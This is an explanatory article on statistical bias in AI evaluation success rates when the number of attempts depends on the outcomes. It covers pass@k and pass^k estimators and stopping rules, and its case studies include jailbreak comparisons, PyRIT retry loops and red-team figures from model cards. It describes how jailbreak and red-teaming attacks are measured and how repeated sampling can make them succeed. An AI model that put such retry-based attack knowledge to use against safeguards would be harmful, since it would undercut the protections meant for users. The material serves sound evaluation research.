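# Combining AI evaluation results when the number of attempts depends on the outcomes

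## What goes wrong when the number of attempts depends on the results?

An AI evaluation measures how often an AI model does something, such as solve a programming problem or comply with a harmful request that testers have disguised. Language models generate their outputs partly at random, so evaluators usually run the same test several times and report the share of tries that succeeded. The number of tries often differs between models or tasks, often because of the results. For example, testers stop once an attack has worked, or they keep probing a model because it has resisted so far. If evaluators then average the results in the usual ways, they can report a success rate far from the true one. Running more tests under the same rule does not fix this, because the error is a bias, meaning a gap between the true value and what the method gives on average over repeated evaluations.

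### Terms and notation

An attempt is one run of a model on a task, or one try at making it misbehave, which a person or a program scores as a success or a failure. A success is whatever event the evaluation counts, so an attack that works is a success even though the model misbehaved. Evaluators group attempts into units, which statisticians call clusters. A unit is either a model or a pair of a model and a task. For each unit, N is the number of attempts, S is the number of successes, and p is the one-shot success probability, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

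Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it with the ratio S/N. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the success rate a team records when attacking an AI system from the underlying probability the team wants to know. Statisticians call that probability the estimand.

Coding tests show why p has to be a probability and not a fixed yes or no for each task. *GPT code editing benchmarks*, by the developer of the open-source coding assistant Aider, reports that OpenAI's models gave different replies to identical requests, even at the setting that should make replies repeatable. On some exercises, some replies passed the tests and others failed.

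Units also differ in p, and an average can hide how much. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts on Llama 2 chat models under dozens of sampling settings. The average one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are). But the success rates of individual prompts changed considerably as the temperature rose. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one.

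Evaluators have two common ways to combine the results of several units. The pooled rate is all successes divided by all attempts:

pooled rate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₘ)

A unit with more attempts counts for more in it. The equal-weight average is the mean of the units' own success rates, so that each unit counts once whatever its number of attempts:

equal-weight average = (S₁/N₁ + S₂/N₂ + … + Sₘ/Nₘ) / m

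If every unit has the same N, the two formulas give the same number. The choice between them matters only when N varies.

### Three models, each tested until its first success

Suppose the evaluators want the mean one-shot success probability of three models, whose individual probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The true value is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.01)/3, or 20.3%. With 100 attempts on each model, they can expect 50 + 10 + 1 = 61 successes in 300 attempts, which is also 20.3%, and both formulas are right on average.

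Now let the testers attack each model until the first success and then stop, with no limit on the number of attempts. Every model ends with S = 1. The wait for a success lasts 1/p attempts on average, so the three models need 2, 10 and 100 attempts. If the testers repeat the whole exercise a thousand times and add everything up, they will have about 3,000 successes in about 112,000 attempts. The pooled rate tends to

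3 / (2 + 10 + 100) = 3/112 = 2.7%,

which is less than a seventh of the true mean. The third model takes up 100 of every 112 attempts, or 89% of the data, and it drags the pooled rate down towards its own 1%.

The equal-weight average does not have this fault, since each model counts once. It tends to 33.2%, which is also wrong, this time on the high side. The trouble lies in the rates that go into the average. A model that succeeds at the first attempt goes into the record with a rate of 100%, and the testers never make the further attempts that would have brought the figure down. For the model with p = 0.5 this happens in half of all rounds. (The exact 33.2% comes from averaging 1/N over every possible length of a test.)

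The pooled rate from a single round can also differ greatly from these long-run figures. The third model has about a 5% chance of succeeding within its first five attempts and about a 5% chance of needing more than 300. If the other two models take their average of 2 and 10 attempts, the pooled rate is 17.6% when the third succeeds at attempt 5 and 1.0% when it succeeds at attempt 300. A team that runs the test once can't tell from the pooled rate alone whether the third model succeeded unusually early or unusually late.

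### Two routes to an informative number of attempts

In the example, the models with the lowest p received the most attempts. Statisticians use the term "informative size" when a unit's number of attempts is related to its success probability. This relation can arise in two ways, which cause different problems.

Testers may assign more attempts to some models because of what they already believe about them. Suppose a team expects the model with p = 0.01 to be the hardest to break and decides, before any testing, to make 10 attempts on the model with p = 0.5, 50 on the model with p = 0.1 and 250 on the model with p = 0.01. It can expect 5 + 5 + 2.5 successes in 310 attempts, a pooled rate of 4.0%. Another team may worry most about the model that breaks easily and reverse the allocation. It can expect 125 + 5 + 0.1 successes, a pooled rate of 42.0%, from the same models and the same total number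 of attempts. Both teams fixed N in advance, so S/N is still right on average for each model, and the expected equal-weight average is 20.3% for both teams.

This kind of imbalance can arise even when nobody has judged a model to be weak. Aider's developer ran the coding benchmark's 133 exercises once for most models and answer formats, but ten times for one version of GPT-3.5, to measure how much the randomness of OpenAI's service affected the score. That version had 1,330 results in one format, compared with 133 for the others. The imbalance did no harm because Aider reported each combination of model and format separately. Pooling the results across models would have counted this version of GPT-3.5 ten times as heavily as GPT-4, which scored better, and made the average too low.

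The number of attempts can also depend on the recorded outcomes themselves, as when a success ends the testing or a failure extends it. The rate S/N for a single model is then biased even before anyone combines it with other models' rates, because a run of attempts that must end in a success is not a fair sample of what the model does.

We can tell which route is at work by asking whether N would help someone who already knew a model's true p predict the outcomes. It wouldn't help if the number of attempts was fixed in advance, but if testing stopped at the first success, N would determine every outcome, since N = 7 means six failures followed by a success.

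Counting pilot attempts in the final results can bias the recorded rate. Suppose a team makes 10 pilot attempts on a model with p = 0.1, then adds 10 more if any succeeded and 90 more if none did. If the team counts only the new attempts, the recorded rate averages the correct 10%. If it counts all of them, the average rises to 11.4%, because the pilot outcomes both determine the length of the test and enter the rate. Early successes lead to a short test in which they weigh heavily, while a pilot with no successes leads to a long test that dilutes it. The team chose N by looking at results in both cases, so a reader can't tell which error to expect from a rule such as "we gave more attempts to the models that resisted" alone.

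A correction for one route can fail for the other. Equal weighting fully corrects the average when testers allot attempts by prior belief, but in the three-model example it replaces an 18-percentage-point underestimate with a 13-point overestimate. If all three models had p = 0.1 and the testers stopped testing each at its first success, the pooled rate would tend to 3/30, the correct 10%, while the equal-weight average would tend to 25.6%. But when the allotments were fixed in advance, pooling produced the incorrect rates of 4.0% and 42.0%. Neither method works in the three-model example because the models differ in p, which biases the pooled rate, and the outcomes determine when testing stops, which biases each model's own rate.

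### Testing protocols that tie attempts to results

Several published tools for testing AI systems contain rules of this kind.

PyRIT, an open-source toolkit for attacking AI systems in tests, can resend a harmful prompt after each failure. The user sets the maximum number of retries, which is zero by default (Microsoft, *pyrit.executor.attack.PromptSendingAttack*). The loop stops at the first success, and each scored failure starts a new conversation if retries remain (Microsoft, *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.single_turn.prompt_sending*). This is therefore the three-model example with a cap, meaning a maximum number of attempts per unit.

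Aider's current benchmark has 225 programming exercises in six languages. A model gets a second try at an exercise only if its first try fails the tests. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the main score is the share of exercises the model solves within two tries.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, runs each test question several times and lets users write a rule for ending the repeats early. The institute's *Early Stopping* suggests skipping the remaining repeats once a model has consistently got a question right or consistently got it wrong, and spending the time on questions near the limit of the model's ability.

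The Institute's optstop package ends testing when its estimate of the success rate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) defines precision by the width of a credible interval, a range that contains the success rate with a stated probability (97% by default). Rates near 0% or 100% generally reach the required width sooner than rates near 50%, so more of the attempts go to cases with middling rates, although the package handles rates below 1% more cautiously.

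How N varies with p therefore depends on the tool. A loop that stops at success gives the most attempts to the units with the lowest p, whereas a precision rule gives the most to units with p in the middle of the range. A correction that assumes resistant models are over-represented does not fit both cases.

Real protocols also depart from the textbook arithmetic in another respect. The average wait of 1/p attempts holds only if p stays the same from one attempt to the next, which is reasonable for a prompt that PyRIT sends again in a new conversation. It is less so for the toolkit's longer attacks. In Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack*, a second language model writes each new prompt in the light of the target's earlier replies and the scores they received, and the exchange continues until the attack succeeds or reaches a maximum, ten turns by default. A later turn in such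 an exchange is a different test from the first one. (The same attack has an option to score only the final turn. It then always runs to the maximum, and the length of the test no longer depends on the result.)

The event that ends testing can differ from the event that counts as success. Aider (2024) ran 300 software problems through a loop that alternated between OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Opus until one of them produced a solution that looked plausible. The loop had correctly solved 23.6% of the problems after two attempts and 26.3% (79 problems) by the end. A plausible but wrong solution also stopped the loop, and p changed between attempts because the loop switched models.

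The leaderboard for the 225 exercises lists enough counts to show how these rules affect actual scores. In Aider's August 2025 run, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting passed 117 exercises on the first try and a total of 198 by the second. It made 225 first tries and 108 second tries, or 333 attempts in all, so the pooled rate is 198/333, or 59.5%. The equal-weight average gives each pair of model and exercise the same weight. The rate is 1/1 for 117 exercises, 1/2 for 81 and 0/2 for 27, so the average is (117 + 40.5)/225, or 70.0%. The table adds two other models from the same leaderboard, calculated the same way.

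| Model and setting | Passed at first try | Passed after second try | Attempts | First-try rate | Pooled rate | Equal-weight average | Rate after two tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 117 | 198 | 333 | 52.0% | 59.5% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| o3-pro (high) | 98 | 191 | 352 | 43.6% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 preview) | 104 | 187 | 346 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 64.7% | 83.1% |

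GPT-5's success rate ranges from 52% to 88%, depending on how it is calculated. The first-try rate and the rate after two tries are easy to interpret. The pooled rate and the equal-weight average are harder to interpret because they mix first tries on all exercises with second tries on only those the model had failed. GPT-5 passed 81 of its 108 second tries (75%), compared with 52% of its first tries, even though the second tries were on the harder exercises. This is presumably in large part because it had by then been given the error messages from the tests.

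The order of the other two models depends on the choice of average. Gemini 2.5 Pro is ahead of o3-pro on the first-try rate and the equal-weight average, but behind on the pooled rate and after two tries. The gaps are small, at most six exercises out of 225, and repeating the runs could well reverse some of them.

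## Which success rate is the evaluation trying to measure?

GPT-5's score on Aider's exercises ranged from 52% to 88% because each formula measured something different. Evaluators have to choose which of these quantities they want to estimate (the estimand) before they can identify or correct bias in a success rate.

### Five rates from the same models

Suppose testers attack each of the three models from the earlier example (p = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01) up to five times and stop at the first success. They might want to know any of the five rates below. The last column gives the true value or, where the rate depends on the testing rule, the value it approaches over many repetitions.

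| Rate | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate | mean of p | 20.3% |
| Success within 5 attempts (pass@5) | mean of 1 − (1 − p)⁵ | 47.6% |
| Success in all 5 attempts (pass^5) | mean of p⁵ | 1.0% |
| Rate per attempt | successes divided by attempts | 13.1% |
| Rate per goal | goals achieved divided by goals tried | 47.6% |

A goal is what the testers are trying to achieve. In this example it is to break one particular model, while in most published work it is to get an answer to one particular harmful request. The rate per goal equals pass@5 here only because every model had the same cap of five attempts. Without a cap, testers would eventually break every one of these models, so the rate per goal would be 100% and the rate per attempt would fall to 2.7%, as in the earlier example. The one-shot rate, pass@5 and pass^5 depend only on the models, so they would be the same under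 any testing rule.

Each rate suits a different kind of user. The one-shot rate suits someone who asks once and uses the first answer. Pass@k suits an attacker who can keep trying and can recognise a harmful answer, or a programmer whose tests can pick out a working solution from several candidates. Pass^k suits a company that wants an AI system to process every refund correctly. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe pass@k as measuring whether retries can turn a failed task into a success, and pass^k as measuring whether success is reproducible.

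The average one-shot rate does not determine either of the others. Putting the average of 20.3% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 67.9% for the three models, well above the correct 47.6%. Retries add little for a model that nearly always succeeds within two or three attempts, or for one with p = 0.01, so the calculation has to start from each unit's own p.

The rates can be far apart for current models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B had a one-shot rate of 51.70%. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10.93% every time. If every task had the same p of 0.517, the model would almost certainly solve all of them at least once, and its chance of solving any given task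 20 times in a row would be about two in a million. The tasks must therefore differ widely in p, with some that the model almost always solves and others that it almost never solves.

The choice of rate also changes how far apart two models appear. In the same tests, Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 percentage points on the one-shot rate (66.50% against 57.37%) and by 30 points on the rate of success in all 20 attempts (47.53% against 17.60%).

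To define the estimand, evaluators also have to specify which tasks the average covers and how much weight each one gets. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an AI system that succeeds with probability 0.2 on one kind of task and 0.8 on another. If three quarters of the tasks users give it are the harder kind, its success rate in use is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. A benchmark with one task of each kind, equally weighted, would give 50%. Milletarì and Kundu also distinguish the mean over a benchmark's own tasks from the mean over the wider population that the tasks came from. Running more attempts per task can make the estimate of the first mean as precise as needed, but it can't remove the uncertainty about tasks that the benchmark left out.

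### A comparison of 392 responses with one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison between estimates of two different quantities. Huang and colleagues (2023) had developed a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They compared it with an established jailbreak, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported attack success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

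For their own method, Huang and colleagues generated 8 responses to each harmful prompt under each of 49 sampling settings, which makes 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising of these, and a second model judged whether it was harmful. For GCG they generated one response per prompt. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of prompts for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the 0.31 is a one-shot rate. (It is only roughly that share, because the judge saw just the response that the scorer had picked. When Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge see every response in their own version of the experiment, the rate was only modestly higher.)

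With 392 attempts, even a very weak attack looks strong. If each response to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count a prompt as a success for GCG if any of 392 attack versions worked, since GCG had already produced 500 versions of each prompt. We can't tell from the published figures which method would have the higher success rate under that comparison.

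Huang and colleagues also claimed that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of the 49 settings, and added some higher temperatures. The average one-shot rate hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

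Two invented prompts show how this can happen. Suppose one has p = 0.40 and the other has p = 0. Their average one-shot success rate is 20%, and their average chance of success within 49 attempts is 50%, because the second prompt never succeeds. Now suppose the higher temperature changes the two values to 0.36 and 0.04. The average one-shot rate is still 20%, but the second prompt now has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts, which raises the average to 93%. The higher temperature therefore makes the risk much larger when someone can ask 49 times, even though the risk from asking once is unchanged.

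The third part of the case study concerns baselines. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, allowing each jailbreak about 50 attempts per prompt. Their baseline was a single response to the unmodified prompt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, this baseline succeeded for 31% of 160 prompts. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified prompts 50 attempts at a temperature of 2.0, the rate rose to 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

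The figure of 0.83 overstates how often the model misbehaved, because many of the 160 prompts were not very harmful and answering a harmless question is not a safety failure. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's usage policy. They also used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so they don't claim that the two results are directly comparable. The figure is still good evidence that most of the apparent advantage of the jailbreaks could come from the extra attempts.

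Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates don't measure how well current models resist attack. But the flaw is in the measurement, and it would make a comparison unreliable on any model.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On the model Vicuna-7B, a jailbreak that rewrites the request repeatedly beat one called DeepInception by 32 percentage points, but it could use up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception had only one. When both could use at most five, DeepInception led by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues also cut the rewriting method's separate searches from five to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal. They tested only 50 requests and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

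They also sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, half of the requests succeeded according to a language model that followed published scoring instructions, and all succeeded according to a simple check for the absence of refusal phrases. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

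Measuring success within k attempts also multiplies a judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never complies, and a judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently of one another. The measured one-shot rate would be 1% instead of zero, which is a small error. But with 100 attempts per request, the judge would wrongly flag at least one response for 63% of the requests. A judge that is accurate enough for measuring a one-shot rate may therefore be useless for measuring pass@100.

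### Why the comparison is hard to repair afterwards

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that converting one kind of success rate into another is often infeasible unless the experimenters recorded their data at a very detailed level. They ran new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were insufficient. In their literature review, they also found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation.

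The summary figure only loosely limits the success rate per attempt. If a unit has probability p of success on each attempt, its chance of success within k attempts is at least p and at most k times p. It equals p when the unit always succeeds or never does, and is close to k times p when p is above zero but far below 1/k. The same limits hold for averages over units. If 89% of prompts have a success within 392 responses, the average success rate per response could be anywhere from about 0.2% (0.89/392) to 89%. GCG's one-shot rate of 31% is within that range, so the published numbers don't show which method is better per response.

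Logging every attempt removes the problem for tests with a fixed number of attempts, because an evaluator can count successes per response and per prompt from the same log. If the attempts are independent repeats, it is enough to log the number of attempts and successes for each prompt.

### Estimating success within k attempts

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to make k attempts on each unit and count the units with at least one success. If the testers have made more than k attempts, they can use all of them. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the standard formula, which they credit to Chen (2021). For a unit with c successes in n attempts, where n is at least k,

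pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts all the sets of k attempts that we could pick from the n, and the numerator counts the sets that contain only failures. The estimate is therefore the share of sets that contain at least one success. A similar formula, which they credit to Yao and colleagues (2025), counts the sets that contain only successes:

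pass^k estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, for example, there are 45 pairs of attempts. In 21 pairs both attempts failed, in 3 both succeeded, and in the other 21 only one did. The estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 53.3%, and the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 6.7%. The evaluators then average the estimates over all units.

This method is unbiased if the testers fixed n in advance and the attempts on a unit are independent with the same p. Any k of the n attempts then have probability (1 − p)ᵏ of all failing, just as k new attempts would. Averaging over all sets of k makes the estimate more precise without changing its expected value. A common shortcut replaces p with c/n in the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives 51% in the example. This result is too low on average when k is 2 or more, because overestimating p raises it by less than underestimating p by the same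 amount lowers it.

Bjarnason and colleagues applied both formulas to ten runs of several AI coding systems on 500 software problems. One system, built on the open model DeepSWE-preview, had a one-shot rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. For k = 1 both formulas reduce to c/n, so a single run per problem gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the one-shot rate. Across the twelve configurations they tested, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

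The pass@k formula breaks down when testers stop at the first success. Every solved unit then has c = 1, and its one success is always the last attempt. Of all the sets of k attempts, a share of (n − k)/n leave out that last attempt, so the formula returns

1 − (n − k)/n = k/n, when n is at least k.

A model that first succeeds at attempt 20 failed its first five attempts, so it should contribute 0 to an estimate of pass@5. The formula gives it 5/20, or 25%. That would be reasonable if the success were equally likely to come at any of the 20 positions, but the stopping rule guarantees that it comes last. Models that succeed within five attempts correctly get full credit. (The formula is undefined when n is below k, but by convention these cases usually count as solved.) The estimate is therefore too high on average, because late successes raise it and no error in the other direction offsets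 them.

For a model with p = 0.1, tested without a cap until its first success, the formula gives an average pass@5 of 67.2%, but the true value is 41.0%. Averaged over the example's three models, it gives 61.1% instead of 47.6%. With k = 1 the formula returns 1/n, which is why the equal-weight average earlier was 33.2%. The next section shows how the size of this error depends on p and on the cap.

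The pass^k formula instead gives estimates that are too low. A record that ends at the first success never contains two successes on the same unit, so for any k of 2 or more, the formula returns 0 whenever n is at least k, even for a model that succeeds 90% of the time.

Evaluators can estimate pass@k much more simply, as the share of all units that succeeded by attempt k. Stopping at a success does not bias this estimate, because the outcome of every unit is still known if all caps are at least k. With k = 5, for example, a unit that succeeded at attempt 3 counts as a success whatever would have happened at attempts 4 and 5, and a unit that had not succeeded by attempt 5 received all five attempts. If a unit reached a cap below k without succeeding, its outcome at attempt k is unknown, and evaluators need the methods for incomplete records described in a later section.

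The simple share also remains valid when p changes from one attempt to the next, but it then measures something different. GPT-5 solved 52.0% of Aider's exercises on the first try and 88.0% within two. If the second try had been an independent repeat of the first, a one-shot rate of 52% would give an expected rate within two tries of at most 1 − 0.48², or 77%, and it would reach 77% only if all exercises were equally hard. With 225 exercises, the excess is too large to be explained by chance. The 88.0% is a sound estimate of how often GPT-5 succeeds within two tries when it sees the error messages before the second, but not of pass@2 for independent attempts.

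### Four flagged prompts in 328

Safety reports from AI developers can also leave the estimand unclear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites the model card (a developer's published description of a model and its tests) for Anthropic's Claude 2, another model from 2023. According to Kaur, the card reports that Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and that in four cases its response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 is 1.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% if we treat the prompts as independent.

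But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The four cases are prompts, and Kaur points out that the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Nobody can therefore calculate the rate per response from the published figures. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, and the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. If it used another rule, such as an average score over the five responses, those limits don't hold, because an unflagged prompt could still have produced a harmful response.

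Kaur adds that, according to the card, the attack worked in about half of the sampled responses in one of the flagged cases. That prompt had a p of roughly 0.5, while most of the others presumably had a p close to zero. Five responses to the same prompt therefore tend to succeed or fail together, so an interval that treated the 1,640 responses as independent would be too narrow.

Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant to claims about deployment, since users receive responses one at a time. That is right for ordinary users. The rate per prompt is closer to the situation of an attacker who can regenerate answers, and five tries is a modest number for an attacker. Both rates would be worth publishing, and Anthropic would have needed only one more count to do so.

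Kaur proposes that developers report the unit they are counting, the numbers of events and trials in that unit, and how many responses they generated per prompt. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for the rate of a harmful outcome, which suggests that such reporting is far from normal practice.

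Complete counts can still mislead when each attempt builds on the last. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each adapted to the previous reply, has carried out only one trial. An independent repeat would restart the whole attack with a different operator or a new random seed. The messages in such an attack don't share a fixed probability of success p, so the natural estimand is the chance that a complete attack of a stated maximum length succeeds.

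## How far does stopping at a success or a failure distort a success rate?

When testers stop at the first success, on attempt N, the unit's observed success rate is 1/N, which on average is higher than its true rate p. The size of the error depends on p and on the cap on attempts. We can calculate it exactly for a single unit whose p is the same on every attempt.

### The average rate under stopping at the first success

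Suppose there is no cap. The first success comes at attempt n if the n − 1 attempts before it fail and attempt n succeeds, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p. The observed rate is then 1/n. To get the average rate over many repetitions, we multiply each possible rate by its probability and add up:

average of S/N = p + p(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − p)²/3 + p(1 − p)³/4 + …

If we take the factor p/(1 − p) outside, the remaining sum is

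(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

This is the standard series for the natural logarithm of 1/p. Therefore

average of S/N = p · ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the same formula and point out that the result is above p for every p between 0 and 1. (A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which an experimenter repeatedly chooses which of several options to sample next.)

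| True p | Average observed rate | Error in percentage points | Observed rate divided by p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.8% | +4.8 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 69.3% | +19.3 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 25.6% | +15.6 | 2.56 |
| 0.01 | 4.65% | +3.65 | 4.65 |
| 0.001 | 0.69% | +0.59 | 6.91 |

The error in percentage points is largest for middling rates, peaking at about 22 points near p = 0.32. The error relative to p grows as success gets rarer. Once p is small, each tenfold drop adds about 2.3 to the ratio in the last column. The ratio usually matters more for rare misbehaviour, since a developer whose model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts would, on average, get an estimate of once in 145.

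A few very short tests cause much of the error. With p = 0.01, half of all tests end within 69 attempts, so the median observed rate is about 1.4%, fairly close to the true 1%. But about 5% of tests end within the first five attempts, with observed rates between 20% and 100%, and these contribute 2.3 of the 4.65 percentage points in the average observed rate.

### Wald's identity

The totals behave much better than the rates. For any stopping rule that uses only the outcomes so far, the expected number of successes is p times the expected number of attempts:

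E[S] = p · E[N].

E[…] is the average over many repetitions of the test. The result, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, requires p to be the same for every attempt and E[N] to be finite.

To prove it, consider any one attempt, say the seventh. The testers decide whether to make it before they know how it will turn out, so if they make it, it succeeds with probability p. Its contribution to the expected number of successes is therefore p times the probability that they make it. The same holds for every other attempt, so E[S] is p times the sum of the probabilities that the testers make each attempt. That sum is E[N], so E[S] = p E[N].

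If each run stops at its first success, S is always 1 and E[N] is 1/p, so E[S]/E[N] = p. Computing S/N for each run and then averaging distorts the success rate, because the average of S/N differs from the average of S divided by the average of N.

Shin and colleagues use the identity to derive a formula for the bias. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is negative if one tends to be low when the other is high. Since S/N times N is just S,

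Cov(S/N, N) = E[S] − E[S/N] · E[N] = p · E[N] − E[S/N] · E[N].

Dividing by E[N] and changing the sign gives

bias = E[S/N] − p = −Cov(S/N, N) / E[N].

When p = 0.1 and attempts stop at the first success, the covariance is 1 − 0.2558 × 10 = −1.558. Dividing by −10 gives a bias of +0.156, which matches the 15.6 points in the table.

The formula shows that the observed rate is biased whenever a unit's long tests tend to have different rates from its short ones. Suppose testers run two tests on a model with p = 0.1, and the first success comes at attempt 1 in one test and at attempt 19 in the other. Together, the tests have 2 successes in 20 attempts, or exactly 10%, but their observed rates of 100% and 5.3% average 52.6%. That average weights the single attempt in one test as heavily as all 19 attempts in the other.

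Shin and colleagues explain the direction of the error by comparing a lucky start with an unlucky one. After a lucky start, the testers stop and report the high rate. After an unlucky start, they continue, and the further attempts pull the rate back towards its true value. The reported rate is therefore too high on average, because the further attempts reduce only the underestimates.

### The effect of a cap

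Most real tests have a cap. Suppose p = 0.1 and the testers stop at the first success or after 10 attempts. All ten attempts fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, and the observed rate is then zero. The expected number of successes is therefore 0.651. The expected number of attempts is 6.51, and 0.651/6.51 is 10%, as Wald's identity requires. For the average observed rate, we add up the first ten terms of the earlier series:

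0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9/2 + 0.1 × 0.9²/3 + … + 0.1 × 0.9⁹/10 = 0.235.

The cap has reduced the average rate only from 25.6% to 23.5%, because most of the bias comes from the first few opportunities to stop. A cap of five would give 20.3% and a cap of two 14.5%. A cap of one would eliminate the bias, because the testers would have no decision to make.

The cap matters more when successes are rare. With a cap of K, the average observed rate is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K times the true p, and it approaches this limit when p is far below 1/K. The multiplier is 2.3 for a cap of 5, 2.9 for a cap of 10 and 5.2 for a cap of 100. A cap of 10 can therefore inflate a very small success rate almost threefold, but not sevenfold as in the last row of the table.

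Testers can also reduce the bias by waiting for more than one success. With p = 0.1 and no cap, the average observed rate is 25.6% if they stop at the first success, 16.5% at the second, about 11% at the tenth and about 10.1% at the hundredth. This agrees with a general result discussed in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019). If the number of attempts on a unit grows without limit, its observed rate converges to the true value, even when the outcomes determine when testing stops. The attempts have to be on the same unit in one continuous test, because averaging the rates from a thousand separate tests that each end at the first success still gives about 25.6%.

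### Pooling works if every unit has the same p

Evaluators can get a correct estimate from those thousand tests by adding up the successes and attempts before dividing. By Wald's identity, this ratio approaches p as the number of tests grows, though it has a small bias when there are few tests. Pooling ten tests that each end at the first success is equivalent to running one test until the tenth success, so the expected result is again about 11% for p = 0.1.

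The same calculation shows what happens when the units differ. If unit i has success probability pᵢ, it contributes pᵢ · E[Nᵢ] successes on average, and the pooled rate over many repetitions tends to

(p₁ · E[N₁] + … + pₘ · E[Nₘ]) / (E[N₁] + … + E[Nₘ]).

This is an average of the true probabilities, weighted by each unit's expected number of attempts. The stopping rule determines these weights, which affect the average only if the pᵢ differ.

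Under uncapped stopping at the first success, E[Nᵢ] is 1/pᵢ, so every unit contributes one success and the pooled rate tends to

m / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₘ).

This is the harmonic mean of the success probabilities, which was 2.7% for the three models in the first section. The harmonic mean is below the ordinary mean unless all the values are equal, and a single small value can lower it a lot. Suppose 99 models have p = 0.5 and one has p = 0.001. The ordinary mean is 49.5%. Together, the 99 models need 198 attempts on average, and the last one needs 1,000, so the pooled rate tends to 100/1,198, or 8.3%. If one model can never be broken, an uncapped test of it never ends, and the pooled rate falls towards zero as the attempts accumulate.

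A cap reduces this effect by limiting how many attempts the most resistant unit can use. For the three models with p = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the pooled rate tends to 20.3% with a cap of 1, 13.1% with a cap of 5, 9.7% with a cap of 10 and 3.5% with a cap of 100. The pooled rate moves from the ordinary mean toward the harmonic mean as the cap rises, so two teams that test the same models with different caps should expect different pooled rates.

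### Stopping at the first failure

Someone who wants to know how reliable a system is may run it until it first fails. The error is then reversed, and the observed success rate is too low on average, because the formula for first successes now applies to failures. A true success rate of 90% gives an average observed rate of 74.4%, and a true rate of 99% gives 95.3%.

Stopping at the first failure also reverses the error from pooling, because the most reliable units now receive the most attempts. For two systems with success rates of 90% and 50%, testers need 10 and 2 attempts on average to see a failure. The pooled rate tends to 10 successes in 12 attempts, or 83.3%, which is higher than the true mean of 70%. The mean of the two observed rates is too low, at 52.6% on average. Stopping at the first success biases both figures in the opposite direction.

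Testers may also stop when the running success rate is high enough. They might choose a threshold for each attempt number in advance and stop as soon as the rate exceeds the current threshold. Shin and colleagues cite a 1968 proof by Starr and Woodroofe that the final rate is then biased upwards for any choice of thresholds, provided the testers are certain to stop eventually. Stopping at the first success is the special case in which every threshold is zero.

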